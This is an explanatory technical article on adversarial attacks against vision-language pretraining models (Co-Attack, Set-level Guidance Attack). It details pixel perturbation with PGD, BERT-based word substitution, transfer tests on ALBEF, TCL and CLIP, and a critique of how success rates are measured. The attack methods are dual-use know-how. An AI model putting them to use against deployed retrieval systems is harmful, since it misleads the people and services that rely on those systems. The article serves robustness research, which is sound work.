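# Set-level and cross-modal guidance attacks on vision-language pretraining models

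## The models, the retrieval test and the attacker's limits

Set-level and cross-modal guidance attacks are adversarial attacks on vision-language pretraining (VLP) models, which are neural networks trained on image-text pairs to give matching images and texts similar representations. An adversarial attack alters an input slightly so that a model gets it wrong. These attacks make barely visible changes to an image's pixels and replace a word in its caption, using each to guide the change to the other. The set-level variants use several captions and several resized copies of the image at once. The attacks are designed to transfer, meaning that an image-caption pair crafted using one model (the surrogate) also fools another model (the target) whose weights the attacker does not have.

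In *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022) attacked vision-language pretraining models with full access to their weights and proposed Co-Attack, a joint attack on image and text. In *Set-level Guidance Attack*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the altered image-text pairs on models the attacker cannot inspect, found that most of the effect disappeared, and proposed the Set-level Guidance Attack to address this. Both groups used ALBEF, TCL and CLIP, which date from 2021 and 2022. *Transform to Transfer* (2026) still reports its results on the same three models.

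### From an image and a caption to a score

Every VLP model discussed here has an image encoder, $f_I$, and a text encoder, $f_T$. Each turns its input into an embedding, a vector of a few hundred numbers. To ask how well image $v$ fits text $t$, the model takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\mathrm{sim}(v,t)=\frac{f_I(v)\cdot f_T(t)}{\|f_I(v)\|\,\|f_T(t)\|}$$

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Pretraining raises it for matching pairs and lowers it for mismatched ones. The vectors' lengths don't affect the score, so an attacker who wants to break a match has to increase the angle between the vectors.

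CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder but nothing that combines them, so Zhang and colleagues call it an aligned model. It comes with a choice of image encoder, and both papers test two versions. CLIP-ViT uses ViT-B/16, a transformer that cuts the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and processes them as a sequence. CLIP-CNN uses ResNet-101, an older convolutional network.

ALBEF and TCL are fused models. They also start with separate encoders, a 12-layer ViT-B/16 for the image and a 6-layer transformer for the text, but a second 6-layer transformer then combines both sets of features into one joint embedding. The two models have the same architecture but different training objectives. This makes them useful for transfer experiments, because a difference in architecture cannot explain an attack's failure to transfer from ALBEF to TCL. BLIP, the fourth model in this literature,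 adds a text decoder, so it can generate captions as well as score them. For retrieval it resembles the fused models, since the version in the MMPretrain library has one head for the separate image and text features and another for the combined features.

### The retrieval test

Most of the evidence comes from image-text retrieval on two collections of captioned photographs. Flickr30K has 31,783 images with five captions each, and MSCOCO has 123,287 images with about five each. The attacks run on the test sets, which have 1,000 images for Flickr30K and 5,000 for MSCOCO.

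In text retrieval (TR) the query is an image and the model ranks all the captions in the test set. In image retrieval (IR) the query is a caption and the model ranks the images. Under R@1, R@5 and R@10, a query counts as correct if a right answer appears among the first 1, 5 or 10 results. Each image has five right captions, and standard scoring code, such as FlagEvalMM's, uses the rank of the highest one. Text retrieval is therefore harder to disrupt, because an attack has to push all five captions out of the top results rather than a single image. Results from Lu and colleagues fit this explanation. When they changed one word per caption on Flickr30K, left the images alone and tested on the ALBEF model they had used to choose the words, the R@10 attack success rate was 1.10% for text retrieval and 10.98% for image retrieval.

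CLIP ranks candidates by cosine similarity alone. ALBEF and TCL compute the same kind of similarity for every image-text pair, but they pass only a shortlist of the best candidates to the fusion encoder, which gives each pair a matching score that determines the final order. The shortlist saves a lot of computation. Flickr30K's test set has 1,000 images and 5,000 captions, so the separate encoders need 6,000 runs, while scoring every pair with the fusion encoder would take five million. The shortlist also gives the attacker a second way to succeed, because the fusion encoder can't recover a correct answer that the altered embeddings have pushed off the list.

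### What counts as a success

The attack success rate is the headline number in all these papers, and the two founding ones do not define it well. Zhang and colleagues print it without a definition. Lu and colleagues call it the percentage of attacks that produce successful adversarial examples, which is circular. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) gives a usable wording: the share of originally correct matches that no longer rank in the top $k$ after the attack. If $C_k$ is the set of queries the model gets right before the attack and $A_k$ the set it gets right afterwards, that is

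$$\mathrm{ASR}@k=\frac{|C_k\setminus A_k|}{|C_k|}$$

The alternative is to report the plain drop in recall over all $n$ queries, $(|C_k|-|A_k|)/n$. The choice matters, because the founding papers disagree about what looks like the same baseline. Both attacked ALBEF on Flickr30K with full access to its weights, altering image and text separately, at most 2/255 per pixel and one word per caption, and aiming at the summary vector of each encoder:

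| Success rate (%) | R@1 (TR) | R@5 (TR) | R@10 (TR) | R@1 (IR) | R@5 (IR) | R@10 (IR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 64.80 | 50.60 | 43.20 | 62.40 | 57.80 | 52.90 |
| Lu and colleagues | 65.69 | 47.60 | 42.10 | 73.95 | 59.50 | 53.70 |

The rows nearly agree at R@10 but differ at image retrieval R@1, a pattern that two different denominators would produce. ALBEF gets almost every unattacked query right within ten results, so at R@10 "all queries" and "originally correct queries" are nearly the same set. It misses more queries at R@1 in image retrieval. If clean recall there were about 84%, losing 73.95% of the originally correct queries would lower recall by 62.4 points.

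The reported figures largely show which denominator each paper used. Zhang and colleagues' text-retrieval rates for ALBEF on Flickr30K are all whole multiples of 0.1%, as they must be when dividing by 1,000 images. Lu and colleagues' results for ALBEF include rates of 11.57%, 52.45%, 65.69% and 77.16%, which are impossible with 1,000 images but match 111, 503, 630 and 740 out of 959. Wizwand's *text retrieval* leaderboard gives ALBEF a clean text-retrieval R@1 of 95.9% on Flickr30K, which is 959 of 1,000 images. The commands in the code repository of *Set-level Guidance Attack* also suggest that the 959 are the images ALBEF got right before the attack, since each command loads a stored index of the original ranks.

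Judging by their CLIP results, Zhang and colleagues (2022) almost certainly report the drop in recall over all queries, while Lu and colleagues (2023) report the share of originally correct queries that fail after the attack, although neither paper says so. For Co-Attack on CLIP-ViT, in image retrieval on MSCOCO, Zhang and colleagues report 32.31%, 55.66% and 64.67% at R@1, R@5 and R@10. Lu and colleagues report 98.80%, 96.83% and 95.33% for the same attack. A drop in recall can't exceed the model's original recall, which for CLIP was low at R@1 and higher at R@10. The first set of figures therefore rises even though the attack removes nearly all the correct results in each case.

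The denominator doesn't explain every gap between the papers. Lu and colleagues' run of Co-Attack on ALBEF reaches 70.13% at image retrieval R@10 on Flickr30K, against 62.76% in the original. The two measures should almost coincide at R@10, so the implementation or settings must have differed. But the denominator is enough to overturn at least one conclusion. Zhang and colleagues inferred that neither ALBEF nor CLIP-ViT was clearly more robust, because their rates were similar (64.80% and 64.00% at text retrieval R@1 on Flickr30K). Lu and colleagues' figures for the same kind of attack are 65.69% and 79.75%.

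*VEAttack* (2025) gives a third wording, describing the success rate as the fraction of adversarial queries whose true match is missing from the top $k$. Taken literally, that would count every query the model already got wrong as a success for the attacker. On the figures above, CLIP-ViT ranks the right MSCOCO image first for only about a third of captions, so the success rate at $k=1$ would be about 67% without any attack.

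### Changing pixels and words

For images the standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker picks a quantity $J$ to increase, such as the distance between the embedding of the altered image and that of the original, and computes how $J$ responds to a small change in each pixel. Every pixel then moves one small step in whichever direction raises $J$, and the procedure repeats:

$$v^{(k+1)}=\Pi_{B[v,\epsilon]}\Big(v^{(k)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla J(v^{(k)})\big)\Big)$$

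Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $B[v,\epsilon]$ is the set of images in which no pixel differs from the original $v$ by more than $\epsilon$. The projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that exceeds this limit back to the nearest allowed value. The formula uses only the sign of the gradient, so pixels with a weak influence on $J$ move as far per step as pixels with a strong one.

For an image classifier, the obvious choice of $J$ is the error on the correct label. Retrieval has no such label, so Zhang and colleagues maximize the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, between the embeddings of the altered and the clean image. This divergence is at its minimum of zero at the clean image, so the gradient there is also zero and a first step from that point would leave the image unchanged. PGD usually avoids this problem by starting from a random point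 inside the permitted range.

Lu and colleagues use a limit of $\epsilon=2/255$ and 10 steps of $\alpha=0.5/255$. Ordinary image files store each color channel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so no value may change by more than two levels. Four steps are enough to reach the limit, and the other six leave room to change direction. Zhang and colleagues use the same limit and number of steps but give the step size as "1.25", without a unit. Some recent work allows larger changes. *Transform to Transfer* uses a limit of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, so its rates are not directly comparable with the older ones.

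Words need a different method, because a sentence has no small step that leads halfway to another word. Both papers use BERT-Attack, which borrows BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks. It works in three steps:

1. Find the influential word. The attacker blanks out each word of the caption in turn and measures how far the text embedding moves. The word whose absence moves it most becomes the one to replace.
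2. Propose substitutes. BERT reads the caption and suggests words that would fit in that position. Both papers keep a list of ten.
3. Keep the most damaging one. The attacker tries each candidate and takes the one that carries the embedding farthest from where it was.

The text attack is usually limited to changing one word per caption. In principle the replacement should preserve the meaning, and Zhang and colleagues describe the substitutions as "semantic-consistent". But *Transform to Transfer* prints examples that change the meaning. In one, people standing in front of an igloo are now in front of an octagon. In others, a pink dress becomes turquoise, and two men sitting on the roof of a house are now on the roof of a capitol. These captions are still grammatical, but they no longer describe the photograph, so a model that ranks the photograph lower for them is arguably right. Any success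 rate that includes the text attack therefore partly measures wrong captions rather than the model's fragility. The image attack doesn't have this problem, because at 2/255 a person sees the same picture.

### What the attacker knows and wants

The attacks are untargeted, meaning they succeed if the right answer drops out of the top results, regardless of what replaces it. *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2025) also tests targeted attacks, where the attacker chooses a text in advance and succeeds only if the altered image appears in the first one or five results for it. This criterion is stricter, so an attack with a high untargeted success rate can still score low on it.

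The attacker has the images, their captions and the surrogate's weights, and can compute gradients through the surrogate freely. They get no information from the target while they build the example. *Feedback-based Modal Mutual Search for Attacking* (2024) distinguishes this kind of attack, a transfer attack, from two other kinds of black-box attack that send inputs to the target and learn from its replies. Score-based attacks use the target's confidence scores, and decision-based attacks use only its final answers. A transfer attack has no such feedback to improve the example, but it leaves no trail of suspicious queries and works against a system the attacker cannot reach until they use the example.

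In other respects the setting favours the attacker. The main experiments let the attacker rewrite the captions as well as the images, but someone who uploads a picture to a search engine could not change other people's queries. Lu and colleagues also ran tests in which only one side changes. The experimenters resize each altered image to suit the target, since ALBEF and TCL take images of 384 by 384 pixels and CLIP takes 224 by 224. In the Flickr30K experiments, the repository loads ALBEF and TCL checkpoints that their developers had already fine-tuned for retrieval on Flickr30K. When an example made on one of these two models is tested on the other, the surrogate and target share an architecture and have trained on the same collection of photographs. They are therefore more alike than an attacker could count on with an unknown commercial system.

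## Perturbing an image with one caption, and why it transfers poorly

The simplest attack on an image-caption pair runs two existing attacks side by side. PGD changes the pixels, BERT-Attack replaces a word, and neither uses the other's result. Lu and colleagues call this combination Sep-Attack. Each half tries only to move its own embedding as far as possible from where it started:

$$v'=\arg\max_{v'\in B[v,\epsilon]}\mathcal{L}\big(f_I(v'),f_I(v)\big),\qquad t'=\arg\max_{t'}\|f_T(t')-f_T(t)\|$$

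Here $v'$ and $t'$ are the altered image and caption, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Zhang and colleagues tested the same combination as their "vanilla" attack. Against ALBEF, their version targets the fusion encoder's joint embedding, while Sep-Attack targets the separate image and text embeddings. This difference complicates several comparisons below.

### How two attacks can cancel out

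Neither objective includes the match between image and caption, which is what the attacker wants to break. If the text attack changes "dog" to "wolf" and the pixel changes happen to move the image's embedding toward wolves too, both embeddings will have moved a long way but will still match.

Zhang and colleagues report a case from visual entailment, a task in which the model decides whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Changing only the image made ALBEF switch from "entailment" to "contradiction". When they also changed a word, chosen independently of the image change, the attack failed. They call this effect "1+1<1". It can happen because the attacker computed the pixel changes using the original sentence, so they may not work with a different one.

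The effect doesn't dominate in retrieval. On Flickr30K, with full access to ALBEF and changes limited to 2/255 per pixel and one word per caption, changing the word alone gave a text-retrieval R@1 success rate of 10.10%, and changing the image alone gave 48.70%. Changing both gave 64.80%, more than the two separate rates added together. These attacks targeted the summary vector of each separate encoder, but changing both inputs also beat changing either one in every other ALBEF retrieval setting that Zhang and colleagues tried.

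In visual entailment, the cancellation does show up in the averages. SSAP, an image-only attack that uses PGD directly against the classifier's output, succeeded on 77.30% of the SNLI-VE test pairs for ALBEF, while independent changes to image and text succeeded on 70.57%. For TCL, the figures were 72.47% and 66.46%.

### Co-Attack: the word first, then the pixels

Co-Attack uses the same two attacks but runs them in sequence, so that the image attack can take the new caption into account. It changes the text first because words are discrete and can't be adjusted in small steps, which would make it hard to optimize a joint objective over word choices. The attacker can then adjust the pixels in small steps to suit the changed caption.

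Against a fused model such as ALBEF, the procedure is:

1. Replace the word whose substitution moves the joint embedding farthest, with the original image as the other input.
2. Hold the altered caption $t'$ fixed.
3. Run PGD on the image to maximize

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f_M(v',t'),f_M(v,t')\big)+\alpha_1\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_M(v',t'),f_M(v,t)\big)$$

Here $f_M(v,t)$ is the joint embedding of image $v$ and caption $t$. The left term measures how far the pixel changes move the joint embedding, given the new caption. The joint term, weighted by $\alpha_1$, measures how far the pixel and word changes together move the embedding from that of the original pair.

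CLIP has no joint embedding. There the attacker picks the word that moves the caption's own embedding farthest, then maximizes

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f_I(v'),f_I(v)\big)+\alpha_2\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_I(v'),f_T(t')\big)$$

The joint term now pushes the altered image away from the altered caption, which is close to what retrieval evaluations measure. It also generally gives PGD a useful gradient at the clean image, where the other term has none.

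Zhang and colleagues set both weights to 3. They tested whole-number values from 0 to 5, for ALBEF on visual entailment and for CLIP-ViT on MSCOCO retrieval, and found that values from 1 to 5 gave similar results, all better than those at 0.

They explain the method in terms of angles. In the joint space, let $\delta_t$ be the displacement that the word change causes, and $\delta_v$ the further displacement from the pixel changes. If $\beta$ is the angle between them, the total displacement has length

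$$\|\delta_v+\delta_t\|=\sqrt{\|\delta_v\|^2+\|\delta_t\|^2+2\|\delta_v\|\|\delta_t\|\cos\beta}$$

Two displacements of equal length add up to twice the length of one when the angle $\beta$ between them is 0°, about 1.4 times at 90°, and exactly the length of one at 120°, where the second change adds nothing. Beyond 120°, the attacker would do better with a single change. Co-Attack therefore tries to make $\beta$ small.

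With separate embeddings, the geometry is reversed. The image and caption start as two nearby points, and the attacker wants to push them apart, so the angle between their displacements should ideally be large. If both points move in the same direction by the same amount, the distance between them doesn't change.

Zhang and colleagues measured these angles on SNLI-VE. Under the independent attack, the angles in the joint space ranged from 0° to 180°, while Co-Attack concentrated them between 0° and 90°. In the separate spaces, Co-Attack shifted the angles toward larger values. These measurements confirm that the optimization changes the angles as its designers intended. They don't show that the angle makes an attack succeed, because the joint term rewards a larger total displacement and the angle changes along with it.

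The guidance runs in only one direction, because the attacker chooses the word before perturbing the image and never revises it. Against CLIP, the choice of word doesn't depend on the image. The objective also includes only one caption, although each image in the retrieval test has about five.

### Results on the model under attack

Zhang and colleagues report the following R@1 success rates for attacks that have full access to the model and can change each pixel by up to 2/255 and one word per caption. The independent attack targets ALBEF's full joint embedding and CLIP-ViT's separate embeddings.

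| Model and dataset | TR, independent | TR, Co-Attack | IR, independent | IR, Co-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF, Flickr30K | 65.70 | 70.60 | 62.92 | 67.22 |
| ALBEF, MSCOCO | 60.54 | 58.84 | 51.08 | 51.13 |
| CLIP-ViT, Flickr30K | 64.00 | 73.80 | 51.08 | 58.14 |
| CLIP-ViT, MSCOCO | 46.34 | 50.98 | 29.75 | 32.31 |

These rates are almost certainly drops in recall over all queries, so they understate the attack's effect on CLIP. Lu and colleagues' text-retrieval rates for CLIP-ViT on Flickr30K are consistent with a model that gets 815 of 1,000 images right before the attack. Dividing the drops of 64.00 and 73.80 points by 0.815 gives about 79% and 91% of the originally correct images. Lu and colleagues measured 79.75% and 93.25% when they ran Sep-Attack and Co-Attack themselves, so the two papers broadly agree about CLIP.

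The results for ALBEF are less clear. On MSCOCO, Co-Attack had a lower attack success rate on text retrieval than the baseline (58.84% against 60.54%), and its R@5 and R@10 rates were lower too. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless write that Co-Attack outperforms all the baselines. The gap is wider against the strongest independent attack in their own analysis, which targeted the full separate embeddings and reached 65.02%. The reversal doesn't look like an accident of one run, because Lu and colleagues found the same order on MSCOCO, with 82.60% for Sep-Attack and 79.87% for Co-Attack.

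The size of the gain on Flickr30K is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues' results for ALBEF list an image-only attack on the full joint embedding twice, once at 60.00% and once, under the name SSAP, at 66.10%. The two sets of figures are identical on MSCOCO, which suggests they come from the same attack. The unexplained six-point difference on Flickr30K is larger than the 4.9 points that Co-Attack adds. When Lu and colleagues ran the independent attack on ALBEF's full joint embedding, they got only 51.09%, against 77.16% for Co-Attack. Coordination therefore adds about 5 points or about 26, depending on whose baseline one uses.

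The evidence for Co-Attack is stronger on visual entailment. Zhang and colleagues report attack success rates of 79.27% for ALBEF and 76.43% for TCL, which are 9 to 10 points above the independent attack. But they are only 2 to 4 points above the image-only attack, so most of the benefit came from removing the damage done by the uncoordinated word change. *A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability Regarding Unimodal Models and Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) later reported the same ranking for ALBEF. The model's accuracy on SNLI-VE fell from 79.91% to 38.42% under separate attacks and to 19.36% under Co-Attack. The paper's own image attack, which uses the task's correct labels and leaves the text unchanged, lowered accuracy to 5.66%.

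### What happens on another model

Lu and colleagues took the image-caption pairs made on ALBEF and gave them to TCL and the two CLIP models. They also ran each half of the attacks on its own. These are their text-retrieval R@1 success rates on Flickr30K, with 2/255 per pixel and one word per caption, counted over the queries each model originally got right:

| Attack made on ALBEF | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
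|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep-Attack, word only | 11.57 | 12.64 | 29.33 | 32.69 |
| Sep-Attack, pixels only | 52.45 | 3.06 | 8.96 | 10.34 |
| Sep-Attack, both | 65.69 | 17.60 | 31.17 | 32.82 |
| Co-Attack, word only | 9.18 | 9.38 | 20.98 | 22.48 |
| Co-Attack, pixels only | 75.50 | 4.64 | 7.24 | 10.09 |
| Co-Attack, both | 77.16 | 15.21 | 23.60 | 25.12 |

Co-Attack's success rate drops from 77.16% on ALBEF to 15.21% on TCL, the model most like ALBEF, with the same architecture. Sep-Attack is less effective than Co-Attack on ALBEF but reaches 17.60% on TCL.

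The poor transfer comes almost entirely from the image changes. When made on ALBEF, Co-Attack's image changes alone fool that model on 75.50% of queries but TCL on only 4.64%. Word changes lose no effectiveness when transferred, and those chosen on ALBEF work much better on CLIP than on ALBEF itself. Most of the attack's effect on the CLIP models therefore comes from the altered caption, which may no longer describe the photograph.

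The same breakdown explains why Co-Attack falls behind Sep-Attack. Co-Attack's pixel changes transfer slightly better to TCL (4.64% against 3.06%) and about as well to CLIP-CNN, but its word changes transfer worse everywhere. Part of the reason may be that Co-Attack picks the word that moves ALBEF's joint embedding, and CLIP has no such embedding. This can't be the whole reason, because words that Lu and colleagues chose against ALBEF's full joint embedding in an independent attack reached 26.75% on CLIP-ViT, between Co-Attack's 20.98% and Sep-Attack's 29.33%.

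Whether coordinating the image and text changes helps or hurts transfer depends on the models and the dataset. Lu and colleagues tested every pairing of the four models, and on Flickr30K Co-Attack did better than Sep-Attack in seven of the twelve transfers. From TCL to ALBEF it reached 23.15% against 20.13%. With either CLIP model as the surrogate, where both attacks aim at the same embeddings, Co-Attack was ahead on every target by less than two points. On MSCOCO, its deficit from ALBEF to TCL was smaller than on Flickr30K, at 32.62% against 32.83%, and it led from CLIP-ViT to CLIP-CNN by 55.08% to 43.11%.

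### The other captions

Lu and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to the use of a single caption. Each Flickr30K image has five captions, and an attack that pushes the image away from one of them does not directly push it away from the other four. On the surrogate model, the image usually stops matching those four too. The target model's embeddings are arranged a little differently, so the image may end up near one of the four again, and the attack on text retrieval then fails.

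To check this they looked at each altered image $v'$, made from an image and one caption $t$, and defined two events:

- Event A: on the surrogate, $v'$ matches none of its captions, including $t$.
- Event B: on the target, $v'$ matches at least one of its captions other than $t$.

With ALBEF as the surrogate and Flickr30K as the dataset, they found:

| Attack | Event A on ALBEF (%) | B given A, TCL (%) | B given A, CLIP-ViT (%) | B given A, CLIP-CNN (%) |
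|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep-Attack | 74.60 | 46.78 | 41.69 | 41.82 |
| Co-Attack | 80.60 | 50.50 | 40.82 | 42.93 |
| Set-level Guidance Attack | 97.20 | 28.91 | 34.67 | 38.58 |

About half of the images that fool ALBEF match one of their other captions on TCL. The share falls to 28.91% under the Set-level Guidance Attack, which uses all the captions at once.

Lu and colleagues also ranked all 5,000 captions for each altered image on ALBEF itself and recorded where the image's own captions landed. If a caption lands far down the list, the attack has successfully pushed it away. Under Co-Attack, the caption that fell farthest landed around place 2,400 and the one that fell least around place 600. For Sep-Attack, the figures were about 2,200 and 600. Even place 600 is well outside the top ten, so the attack succeeds on ALBEF. But they argue that the caption that fell least has the smallest margin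 and is the most likely to return to the top ten when the model changes.

The argument requires that pushing an image away from a caption on one model also tends to push it away on another. To test this, the paper tracks the caption $t$ alone. Among the Co-Attack images that no longer matched $t$ on ALBEF, 40.51% also failed to match it on TCL. The paper compares this with the overall transfer rate of 15.21% and concludes that success against a particular caption carries over. This comparison overstates the support for that conclusion, because the 15.21% counts only images that no longer matched any of their five captions, which is much harder to achieve than a mismatch with one.

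A more serious problem is that Lu and colleagues describe the figure of about one half as the share of transfer failures that the other captions cause, but they measured the share of ALBEF-fooling images that match another caption on TCL. An image on which the attack has no effect would usually match another caption too. Their rates for TCL imply that it ranks a correct caption first for about 95% of the unaltered images. If each of an image's five captions is equally likely to rank first, a caption other than $t$ does so for about 76% of them. If a "match" only requires a place in the top five or ten, the share should be higher still. Lu and colleagues give no such baseline, so a rate of 47% or 51% could simply mean that the pixel changes barely affect TCL.

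The lower figure for the Set-level Guidance Attack has the same weakness, because any attack that transfers better, for whatever reason, will leave fewer images matching any of their captions. The ranks are also inconclusive. They come from the surrogate, so they don't show that the caption ranked 600th there is the one that matches again on TCL. Sep-Attack's image step doesn't use a caption, yet it leaves nearly the same spread, so a single guiding caption can't be the cause of the spread.

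Lu and colleagues varied only the number of captions in the set-level attack, transferring from ALBEF to TCL on Flickr30K with budgets of 2/255 for the image and one word for the text. The text-retrieval R@1 success rate was 45.94% with five captions and 40.04% with one. More captions do help, which supports the diagnosis. But using a single caption is a fairly small handicap, because the attack already had about 25 points of its 31-point lead over Co-Attack with one caption.

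### Borrowing momentum and input diversity from image classification

Poor transfer was an old problem in image classification, and researchers there had developed remedies that slot into PGD. Lu and colleagues tried three. Momentum (MI) adds a running total of earlier gradients to the current one, so that each step follows a direction that has persisted rather than the latest fluctuation:

$$g^{(k+1)}=\mu\,g^{(k)}+\frac{\nabla J(v^{(k)})}{\|\nabla J(v^{(k)})\|_1}$$

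Here $\mu$ sets how much of the previously accumulated gradient to keep, and the sign of $g^{(k+1)}$ replaces the sign of the plain gradient in the PGD step. Input diversity (DIM) randomly resizes and pads the image before computing the gradient, so that the perturbation depends less on exact pixel positions. PNA_PO, a method for vision transformers, ignores the gradient that flows through the attention weights and updates only a random selection of patches at each step.

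All the rates below are for text retrieval at R@1 on Flickr30K, with ALBEF as the surrogate and the same limits of 2/255 and one word:

| Attack | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep-Attack | 65.69 | 17.60 | 31.17 | 32.82 |
| Sep-Attack with momentum | 58.81 | 16.02 | 23.07 | 26.56 |
| Sep-Attack with input diversity | 56.41 | 16.75 | 24.17 | 25.54 |
| Sep-Attack with PNA_PO | 40.56 | 18.44 | 22.33 | 26.95 |
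| Co-Attack | 77.16 | 15.21 | 23.60 | 25.12 |
| Co-Attack with momentum | 64.86 | 25.40 | 24.91 | 26.31 |
| Co-Attack with input diversity | 47.03 | 22.23 | 25.64 | 26.95 |

Every add-on weakened the attack on ALBEF. Zhang and colleagues also found that momentum weakened their image-only attack on the same dataset, from 66.10% to 61.20% on ALBEF and from 56.20% to 48.10% on CLIP-ViT. Lu and colleagues conclude that techniques from image classification help little unless the attack also models how images and captions relate.

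That summary is fair for Sep-Attack but too harsh for Co-Attack. Adding momentum, a one-line change to the optimizer, raised Co-Attack's transfer to TCL from 15.21% to 25.40% in text retrieval and from 29.49% to 38.69% in image retrieval. Input diversity raised the text-retrieval rate on TCL to 22.23%. Both text-retrieval results are still far below the set-level attack's 45.42%. On the CLIP models, input diversity did slightly better than momentum, but neither gained more than about two points.

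Momentum helps Co-Attack but not Sep-Attack, possibly because of how their first few steps differ. Sep-Attack's image objective has no gradient at the clean image, so its early direction depends largely on the random starting point, and momentum then preserves that arbitrary direction. Co-Attack's joint term gives it a meaningful direction from the start. Nobody has tested this explanation on these two attacks.

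The Sep-Attack results for CLIP are also odd. With momentum, the attack reached 23.07% on CLIP-ViT, although Sep-Attack's word changes alone had reached 29.33%. Either the new pixel changes cancelled some of the effect of the word changes, or the experiments with add-ons used different words. The second explanation seems likelier, because words that Lu and colleagues chose against the full text embedding, rather than its summary vector, reached 23.31% on their own. If so, the lower score is weak evidence that momentum harms Sep-Attack on CLIP.

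Later work is kinder to these techniques. Zheng and colleagues use captions to steer the image and report that momentum and resized copies of the image then significantly improve transfer. Their objective differs from Co-Attack's. For an image with $n$ matching captions, original and altered, whose embeddings are $\omega_{y_1},\dots,\omega_{y_n}$, they maximize

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{\exp\big(f_I(v')\cdot\omega_{y_i}\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(f_I(v')\cdot\omega_j\big)}$$

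where the sum over $j$ runs over the captions of all the images in the batch. The gradient pushes the image away from its own captions and also pulls it toward whichever wrong caption is nearest. An attack that only maximizes the distance from the clean image has no such destination. Zheng and colleagues compared the two principles on SimCLR, an image encoder that learns without captions, using the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and the average embedding of each category in place of captions. The guided attack lowered classification accuracy more than the unguided one.

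Caption guidance doesn't guarantee transfer, even with an elaborate loss. In preliminary experiments, *On Success and Simplicity* found that supposedly transferable objectives borrowed from contrastive learning, which set the matching pair against other pairs, mainly raised white-box success and helped little or not at all against other models. Its image attack instead uses plain cosine similarity and a momentum-based optimizer that seeks flat regions of the loss, where the attack keeps working if the image or the model changes slightly.

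## How set-level guidance uses several captions and image scales

Like Co-Attack, the Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA) uses PGD to change the pixels and BERT-Attack to change the words. SGA pushes five resized copies of the image away from five captions at once, whereas Co-Attack uses one image and one caption. SGA then chooses the word changes again to suit the new image. Lu and colleagues added the extra captions because images that no longer matched one caption on the surrogate model often still matched another on the target.

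### The caption set and the scale set

For each image $v$, the attacker first collects a caption set $\{t_1,\dots,t_M\}$. Lu and colleagues use the best-matching captions in the dataset, about five per image. On Flickr30K, where every image comes with five captions, that should be all of them. These captions are also the correct answers in the text-retrieval test, so the attacker knows in advance every caption that could still match the image. This assumption is generous, because someone altering a photograph from their own phone would have to write the captions or generate them with a captioning model.

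The scale set contains copies of the image at 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5 times its original size. The attacker resizes the image with bicubic interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of nearby pixels in the original, and then adds random Gaussian noise. Resizing doesn't change what the image shows, so the copies should match the same captions as the original. Lu and colleagues therefore call this an "alignment-preserving augmentation".

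The resized copies are meant to make the perturbation less fragile. A pattern that works only at exact pixel positions will stop working when the image changes size. If it has to lower the match at five sizes at once, it can rely less on such details, which probably differ between the surrogate and the target. Input diversity uses the same idea but tries one random size per step, while SGA uses all five in every step.

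The noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is about 13 of the 255 brightness levels. The attacker may change a pixel by at most two levels. The noise doesn't break this limit because the attacker adds it only to the copies used to compute gradients, never to the finished image. But the perturbation has to remain effective under random changes to the same pixels that are several times its own size.

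ALBEF takes images of 384 by 384 pixels, and a half-size copy is only 192 by 192. The attacker presumably has to enlarge it before encoding it, although Lu and colleagues don't describe this step. If so, the encoder receives a blurred image at the original size, and the copy at 1.5 times, once shrunk back, is almost unchanged apart from the noise.

### Text, image, text

SGA starts with the captions. For each one, the attacker looks for the word change that makes it match the clean image as badly as possible:

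$$t_i'=\arg\min_{\tau\in B[t_i,\epsilon_t]}\mathrm{sim}(v,\tau),\qquad i=1,\dots,M$$

Here $\tau$ runs over $B[t_i,\epsilon_t]$, the set of captions that differ from $t_i$ in at most $\epsilon_t$ words. The experiments use $\epsilon_t = 1$. $\mathrm{sim}$ is again the cosine similarity between image and caption. Sep-Attack, by contrast, chooses its words without using the image.

The attacker then holds these $M$ changed captions fixed and runs PGD on the image:

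$$v'=\arg\max_{v'\in B[v,\epsilon_v]}-\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{f_T(t_i')}{\|f_T(t_i')\|}\cdot\sum_{s\in S}\frac{f_I(g(v',s))}{\|f_I(g(v',s))\|}$$

Here $S$ is the list of five scales, and $g(v',s)$ is the altered image resized by the factor $s$. $B[v,\epsilon_v]$ contains the images that differ from $v$ by at most 2/255 per pixel. The minus sign makes PGD lower the similarity. Each fraction is an embedding normalized to length 1, so only its direction affects the similarity.

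Finally the attacker goes back to the text and chooses the word change again, this time against the altered image:

$$t'=\arg\min_{\tau\in B[t,\epsilon_t]}\mathrm{sim}(v',\tau)$$

The only difference from the opening formula is $v'$ in place of $v$. The search still centres on the original caption $t$, so the attacker discards the earlier word change. Building on that change could alter two words and break the limit. The captions from the first stage are therefore used only to guide the changes to the image.

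The last stage probably has fewer substitutions to choose from than the formula allows. As *On Success and Simplicity* describes the procedure, the text attack finds the influential word from the caption alone. Both text stages start from the same caption, so they should pick the same word, and BERT should suggest the same ten substitutes each time. The last stage can then only choose a different one of those ten, and it changes nothing if the word that fits the clean image worst also fits the altered image worst. Lu and colleagues don't report how often that happens.

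Only the image attack also uses set-level guidance. It moves the image, at several sizes, away from several captions, while the text attack moves each caption away from one image at one size. Lu and colleagues write that the text attack could also benefit from more paired images, but their formulas don't include them.

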